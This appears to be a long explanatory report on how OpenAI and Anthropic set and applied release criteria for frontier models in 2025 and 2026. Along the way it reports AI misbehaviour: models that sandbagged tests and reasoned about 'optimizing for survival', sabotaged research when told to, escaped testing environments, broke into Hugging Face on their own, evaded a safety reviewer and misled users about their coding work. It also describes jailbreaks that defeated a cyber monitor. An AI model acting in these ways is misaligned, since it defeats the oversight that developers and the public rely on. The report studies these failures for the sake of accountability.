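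OpenAI relied on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the warning level on all of them. In one, the model attacks an emulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Another test, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI had judged the older model not consistent enough to be rated High, but with 34 challenges run three times each, the gap was about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The network result is more convincing evidence of a difference between the models. However, the outside security lab Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of the challenges in the lab's own test of multi-stage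 attacks.

### The disputed wording

The framework's table of cyber rules describes the risks of a High model in one column and lists the safeguards OpenAI will require in the next. These include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means heavy use of the model inside OpenAI. This protection covers cases where the model itself is the threat, such as when it deceives staff, sabotages research or gets around its controls.

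That entry has no further condition. But the column on risks describes a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

OpenAI says the condition in the risks column also limits when the safeguards are required. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

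The dispute was about whether the safeguards requirement applied, since OpenAI did not argue that it had the safeguards. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitor reviewed actions only after they had happened. The company conceded that this monitoring was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes.

### Which reading is more convincing

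The plain wording supports the Midas Project's reading, since the safeguards column does not mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, gave the same reading of the table before anyone had a stake in this model, though it qualified that reading with "probably".

A second table, which covers less developed risks, gives OpenAI some support. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment report if a model is High in any of the main categories. This makes most sense as a rule for models that have both long-range autonomy and a High rating in a main category. Otherwise every model rated High in biology would need a misalignment report too, which nothing in the biology rules suggests. So OpenAI probably did have autonomy in mind when it wrote the framework, but it left the condition out of the entry where readers would look for it.

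The two readings place the burden of proof differently. On OpenAI's own reading, a lack of evidence for autonomy was enough. OpenAI could instead have accepted that the misalignment requirement applied and argued that GPT-5.3-Codex met it, since an appendix to the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to do so. That argument would have required evaluations showing that the model could not act alone. OpenAI had none that it considered robust, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

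The company thus added cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High cyber ability, but omitted misalignment safeguards because it had not seen autonomy. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerously autonomous and the substitute tests miss dangerous autonomy 40% of the time. If the model passes them, the chance is still about 15%. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger would add the safeguards, while one that waits for evidence of danger would not.

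The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's card describes the network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. But the framework's definition of autonomy is demanding, and a model that could not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attacks may well not meet it.

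Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model and found few cases of covert deception. It also found that the model beat human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to, and that it sometimes underperformed on purpose, in some cases reasoning about "optimizing for survival". These were short tasks in a simple simulated setting, but Apollo warned that the gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI was making that kind of argument.

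### What came of the allegation

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

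Only five months after OpenAI considered a model insufficiently autonomous, later and more capable models attacked another company without instructions to do so. Because different models were involved, the break-in does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, but it does show the danger of making a safeguard depend on an ability that the company cannot measure well.

OpenAI had promised in the February card to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. In August it said it was rewriting the whole document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for internal use.

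### Who writes, interprets and changes the criteria

OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met it. Its framework keeps these decisions inside the company. The internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework at least once a year, but company leadership makes the final decision on both changes and releases. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account from the Midas Project's side, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

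*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the framework permits with what it appears to promise. Its conclusion is strong but defensible, because the chief executive can accept any remaining risk. A company could follow its framework faithfully without being bound to, but the paper is about what outsiders can rely on.

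Vague criteria leave the most to the company's judgement. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the phrase still leaves to OpenAI to decide. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, that could get past the monitor OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber help. They found six complete ones, using earlier models. OpenAI decided these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. The UK AI Security Institute then built another in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

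OpenAI argued that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that its monitoring would still catch people who used them. This is partly reasonable, because someone who sends the same forbidden request 200 times is likely to attract attention. But the criterion does not specify how many jailbreaks, or how easy a jailbreak, would have stopped the release.

Definitions can matter as much as thresholds. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released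 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along. Google's first answer would have been weak even if the update did run on Gemini 3 Pro, because the framework covers material increases in performance and the score had more than doubled.

More exact criteria make violations easier to spot, though they don't prevent them. xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty but made an exception for Grok Code Fast 1. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Outsiders could see how narrow that margin was, but the score might reflect real improvement, chance, or training aimed at the test.

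In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall was in practices that some competitor had already adopted.

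Nearly all the companies were weakest in the same areas. They rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified which model abilities would lead them to pause development, or searched systematically for risks they had not thought of. The study graded what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Even so, a company will seldom be caught breaking a criterion that has no number and no stopping point.

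### When a rival is less careful

The framework's clause on rivals, described earlier, also lets OpenAI openly relax its safeguard requirements after a less careful developer releases a model, as long as overall risk does not meaningfully increase and OpenAI stays more protective than that developer. OpenAI must share information showing that it is still more protective. It did not invoke the clause for GPT-5.3-Codex.

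The case for the clause is that safeguards do less good when a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with an attack from an unprotected model, making a second model refuse the same help mostly inconveniences honest users, such as security staff looking for flaws in their own systems. It is also better for a company to relax a rule openly, under stated conditions, than to reinterpret it quietly.

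One objection to the condition is that the two models may not be interchangeable. They may have different strengths, prices and users, and an attacker who fails with one may succeed with the other. Another is that if five developers each relax their safeguards by too little to be "meaningful", the total increase in risk may be large, though none of them has broken the condition. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it also means that the least careful developer could set the level the others are measured against.

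A less conspicuous part of the framework may matter more. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge these routine comparisons publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause, and outsiders would probably not find out.

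### What the law requires at release

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It prohibits misleading statements about compliance but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption might have helped OpenAI in an argument over ambiguous wording. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

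The law lets developers decide where to set a threshold, which tests to run and how long to spend on them. It does not require an independent audit or government approval before release. It mainly requires a company to keep its own promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

OpenAI's later conduct is at least consistent with that incentive. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has replaced the Preparedness Framework as its official framework under the California law. The newer document copies much of the old definition of High cyber ability into a level called "Tier 2", but attaches no specific safeguards to it. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that bring risk to acceptable levels. The new framework has no counterpart to the disputed entry on misalignment or the clause on rivals. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation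 of its approach and goes beyond legal requirements in places. But if the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again, critics would find it harder to turn it into a legal claim. Anthropic had also written a separate, thinner document for SB 53 before the law took effect.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more justification. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, whose obligations for these models began to apply in August 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter must explain in a report on each model why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it also documents the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A template by METR (2025) that follows the code has further sections on independent assessors, serious incidents and record-keeping.

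Companies send the full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. The report gives regulators an argument they can question, which California's law does not clearly require. The code still lets each company propose its own risk levels. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

SB 53 remained a law about disclosure. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's reporting and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company revealed it. The state must review the law every year.

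People disagree about whether legislators should write stricter criteria themselves. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to fix the best standards in law. Gallagher accepts that officials should not write the technical rules but objects to leaving them to the companies. She would follow the example of American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. Such a body could have ruled on what "in conjunction with" meant before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. But it would need people who understand frontier models well enough to write the rules, and many of them work for the companies it would oversee.

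## Anthropic's release criteria from Claude Opus 4 to the delays of November 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's models became too capable for many of the tests the company had used to decide how to release them. At first it relied on a controlled trial, though the result was inconclusive. Later it relied on a staff survey, then on estimates of how fast its own research was moving. By the end of this period, it was delaying a training run without citing a failed test.

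### Claude Opus 4 and the biology trial

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under weaker protections.

The company's system card for Claude 4 describes a controlled trial on the biological part of this question. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored how well each plan covered the necessary steps. The average score was 25% without a model, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times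 the score without a model.

That ratio does not translate directly into a level of risk. A working weapon requires much more than a good plan, and the trial did not test laboratory skill, which OpenAI regards as the main thing a novice lacks. But a real attacker could spend far longer than two days with the model. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3. It left Sonnet 4 at the level below. The main additions under ASL-3 were classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. The classifiers are separate AI systems that check conversations and block help with such weapons.

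This precaution was fairly easy for Anthropic to take because it already had the safeguards, most customers never ask about pathogens, and it could sell the model on the day it announced the decision. The same reasoning is much harder to follow when the required safeguards do not exist yet, because a company that cannot rule out a danger then has to hold back the model.

The precaution also works only if the safeguards do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. The company had to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. More testing of the models would not have revealed this gap.

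### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so those tests could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

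Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better scaffolding and tools. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If Anthropic had picked them at random and 17% of their colleagues had disagreed, a unanimous "no" would still have had a 5% chance of occurring. The larger problem is probably that even a survey of all staff would not measure the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. All 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they may have had the same blind spots.

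The survey also addressed the threshold as Anthropic had written it, which was not quite the same as the danger that motivated it. A model that does most of a researcher's work but cannot manage an ambiguous project for a week is not a drop-in replacement, so an honest respondent would answer "no". Such a model could still greatly accelerate research, as the productivity estimates suggest.

Even so, the survey had advantages over a benchmark, because the respondents had used the model for actual research, and their work could not become saturated the way a fixed set of tasks can. The survey would have been better evidence if Anthropic had collected anonymous probability estimates from many more people and had decided in advance how many worried respondents would change its decision.

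Anthropic made its longer argument in a risk report that month, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been right. METR (2026) published the original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report.

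METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In both reviews, outsiders could question the reasoning as well as the scores.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy later in February 2026. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

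Anthropic also conceded that the old policy had not worked as it had hoped. Tests often could not show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. The company had expected its thresholds to help build agreement among developers and governments, but governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections for more capable models, such as security against the best-resourced states, were probably more than any one company could provide.

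Together, these admissions explain why the change came when it did. Anthropic's tests were giving more and more unclear results. An unclear result had led to extra filters for Opus 4, but at the next levels it could have forced Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic replaced the fixed commitments with promises of regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and outside review in some circumstances. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if, in its own judgement, it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

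In the same TIME article, Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold is crude, but staff and outsiders can see when a company has crossed it. Defenders of the new policy reply that such commitments were always meant to lead to regulation and often included escape clauses. That explanation of their purpose is reasonable, but many people had taken the promise literally.

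Anthropic's broader argument for staying at the frontier is that a leading company can show that a safety practice is feasible, and competitors then copy it, partly to attract staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leader, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

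In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in competitors copying them. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The disagreement depends largely on how safe a developer can make a model by working carefully. Spreading good practices matters a great deal if careful work is enough, but faster AI development may matter more if it isn't.

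### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic declined to offer its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The evidence of danger was much clearer than it had been for Opus 4 or Opus 4.6, because the model had already demonstrated a dangerous ability. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

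Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Results like these hold even if testers could have tried harder, since further effort could only have revealed more ability.

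The company gave access to selected software makers and defenders so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Refusal training cannot easily separate defense from attack, because someone fixing a program may ask for nearly the same analysis as someone attacking it. Choosing the users was therefore a more reliable safeguard than judging each request. Defenders needed time to repair thousands of flaws, but the safeguard was temporary because competitors were likely to build comparable models within months.

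Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report* later criticised the company for leaving cyber risks out of the core threats in its risk reports, although he understood the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own. So the company's most cautious release decision up to then came from judgement outside its written criteria. This is some evidence that a company can act responsibly without a binding rule. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they would have had no text to cite if Anthropic had decided the other way.

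Restricted access makes outside checking harder as well, a difficulty that Simula later raised about the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The August risk report and METR's review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy, a 186-page document covering February to July. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

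With those tests saturated, Anthropic looked more directly at how fast its research was moving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products and systems. According to the public report, AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress at roughly double the earlier pace.

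The private version was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

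METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but a reader would have been unlikely to guess from it that the company was almost at the threshold and might have passed it.

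METR's broader study took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The evaluators neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

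Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

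The estimate also includes the effects of causes other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On a simple reading, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's outer figures gives a range from about 1.2 to 2.6. This range falls on both sides of a threshold of two, so the evidence does not show a clear pass.

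Staff opinion would have given a very different answer. Employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computing power, and the experiments may not produce a better model. The polls are a good reason to be careful with productivity estimates like those in the Opus 4.6 survey.

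On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock listing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here because, if a model helps build its successor, a company that waits for firm measurements may already have the successor by the time it responds. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic could make the declaration without conceding that its July models had crossed the line. If they had, Anthropic acknowledged it nearly four months late, which at twice the old pace of progress is equivalent to almost eight months at the old pace.

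In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a better reason than protecting its reputation, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger under study. But the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR noted.

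### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Conventional external evaluators usually receive a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, while embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people making them. Their tasks include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, finding blind spots and reporting incidents, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

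Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work and that the company was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and internal tools.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR evaluators at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without the company having a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). For example, in METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed much of the evidence, but METR kept its conclusions and could disclose that important evidence was missing. These terms are better than those METR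 had at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions.

Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding preferable. A firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks it to change a finding. Anthropic has also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

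*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

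Gyges wrote this before METR's two November documents, which contradicted the August report on a point that mattered to Anthropic. Personal ties evidently did not prevent an unwelcome finding. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR could tell the public that a threshold had plausibly been crossed but could not make Anthropic respond or stop a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legally requiring frontier developers to publish risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This would at least make it harder for a company to end independent evaluations when the findings become inconvenient.

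### The three delays disclosed on November 30

In his second essay on pacing AI development, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed three separate delays, which press accounts often merge. Johnson (2026) opens *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* by applying the six weeks to a public release, but the passages he quotes later describe different decisions. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training.

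| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pre-training of the next model | Better security for the model's weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

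Only the first is a decision about releasing models to the public. Anthropic found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and delayed some launches. The criterion applies to the safeguards and becomes stricter as models become more capable. This is sensible, because a safeguard failure matters more when the model can do more harm. The passage gives no figure for how well the classifiers performed or needed to perform. OpenAI had faced a somewhat similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, when testers found six complete jailbreaks, and decided that these did not block the release. Without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic applied a stricter standard than OpenAI or had a worse problem.

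The second delay limited how Anthropic's own staff could use a model. Internal use makes misuse by strangers less of a concern and unauthorised actions by the model more of one, because the model may have access to research systems and to the training of its successors. That summer, models from several developers, including Anthropic, had escaped internal testing environments, and some had hacked into real systems. Most of the evaluation categories in a system card would not help much with this decision, because the company needs to know whether its monitoring would catch a capable model doing something it shouldn't.

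The third delay came before pre-training, so there was not yet a model to test. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic decided that it needed better alignment and security before starting. According to the essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and the delay was not a response to an incident or a credible concern about one.

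Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, lists the planned work as fixing security flaws, using highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, removing problems from training data and replacing outside software with Anthropic's own. Nolan adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

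If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it will extend the delay. It will judge its own progress against a standard that outsiders do not have. Its embedded evaluators could make that judgment more credible by publishing what the company set out to fix and whether it succeeded.

Alongside the delays, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to improve the abilities of future ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14 days is about as long as METR had with some OpenAI models.

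### Commercial pressure and the stock listing

The delays probably set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is also a sacrifice, and it is harder to fake than a change of date.

Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, however, and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time, though far from all. A company progressing at twice its former rate would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at its old rate in a year, even if it stopped completely for six weeks. The delay gives safety staff more time before the next model, but it does not return Anthropic to its 2024 pace.

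Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had sacrificed by delaying. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would use the computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another thought the reassigned staff and the security work made the sacrifice real, but suggested that it had become easier to make because Chinese developers were falling behind and OpenAI, which cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems. Both explanations could be partly true. A delay still improves safety when the company has little to lose, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do when it has more to lose.

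Anthropic began trading publicly on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei disclosed the delays eleven days later. Despite the delays, the shares rose about 7% at the market's open and closed 15.9% higher.

One day of trading in a newly listed company is too little evidence to conclude that the market rewards caution. The price could have risen because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. At most, the day's trading suggests that announcing a six-week delay did not cause an obvious financial penalty. Investors might react differently to a year's delay, or to one during which a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

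Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web reported that the coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

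The delays answer part of this criticism. Some critics of the February change had feared that Anthropic would never pause unless a rule forced it to, but nine months later it held back releases, internal use and training at the same time, so commercial pressure evidently did not decide every question. The delays do not answer the charge about racing, because Anthropic still intends to build the next model and still uses AI to accelerate its research. The 14-day wait restricts that use only slightly, and the company can end the experiment whenever it likes.

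The statement and the protests also make Anthropic's motives harder to judge. A company under public attack for recklessness has a commercial reason to look careful, especially when it sells to cautious businesses and recruits people who worry about AI. Amodei would probably accept this description, because his theory depends on such incentives. But these incentives reward caution that customers and recruits can see, such as a six-week delay. Those groups could not see an eleven-month gap in the classifiers until Anthropic disclosed it.

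## GPT-6 Astra: a release supported by many categories of evaluation

Almost three months before Anthropic disclosed its delays, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the most dangerous level of OpenAI's own scheme. In its system card, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in nearly every category. The release is a good test of how much a long list of good results can justify, because the evidence was unusually broad and OpenAI acknowledged the danger.

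### The results and the standards behind them

The table summarises OpenAI's system card of September 3, 2026, including corrections from later that month. The last column shows whether OpenAI compared Astra with Sol (relative) or used a fixed level or criterion (absolute).

| Category | Main result | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | At least as safe as Sol in every subcategory | Relative |
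| Users under 18 | Safer than Sol in all six subcategories | Relative |
| Harmful requests with images | Generally safer than Sol, with a small decline on hate that chance could explain | Relative |
| Jailbreaks, without outer safeguards | Refused 91.5% to 98.3% of attacks, depending on the topic; Sol refused 5.8% to 59% | Relative |
| Prompt injection | Resisted 99.79% of attacks; Sol resisted 96.23% | Relative |
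| Health advice | Scored 64.7 on a test of clinicians' uses; Sol scored 60.5 | Relative |
| Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Safer than Sol in all three | Relative |
| Factual errors | Substantially fewer than Sol | Relative |
| Obeying restrictions | Never tried to get around an automated safety reviewer; Sol did in 5% of runs | Relative |
| Honesty about coding work | Misled users a quarter as often as Sol | Relative |
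| Workplace tasks | Unintended outcomes in 3.0% of runs with default instructions; Sol had 8.0% | Relative |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 34 serious flags; Sol had 73 | Relative |
| Ease of monitoring | Worse than Sol | Relative |
| Biology and chemistry | High | Absolute |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Absolute |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Absolute |
| Outside attempts to jailbreak the protected model | None met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak | Absolute |

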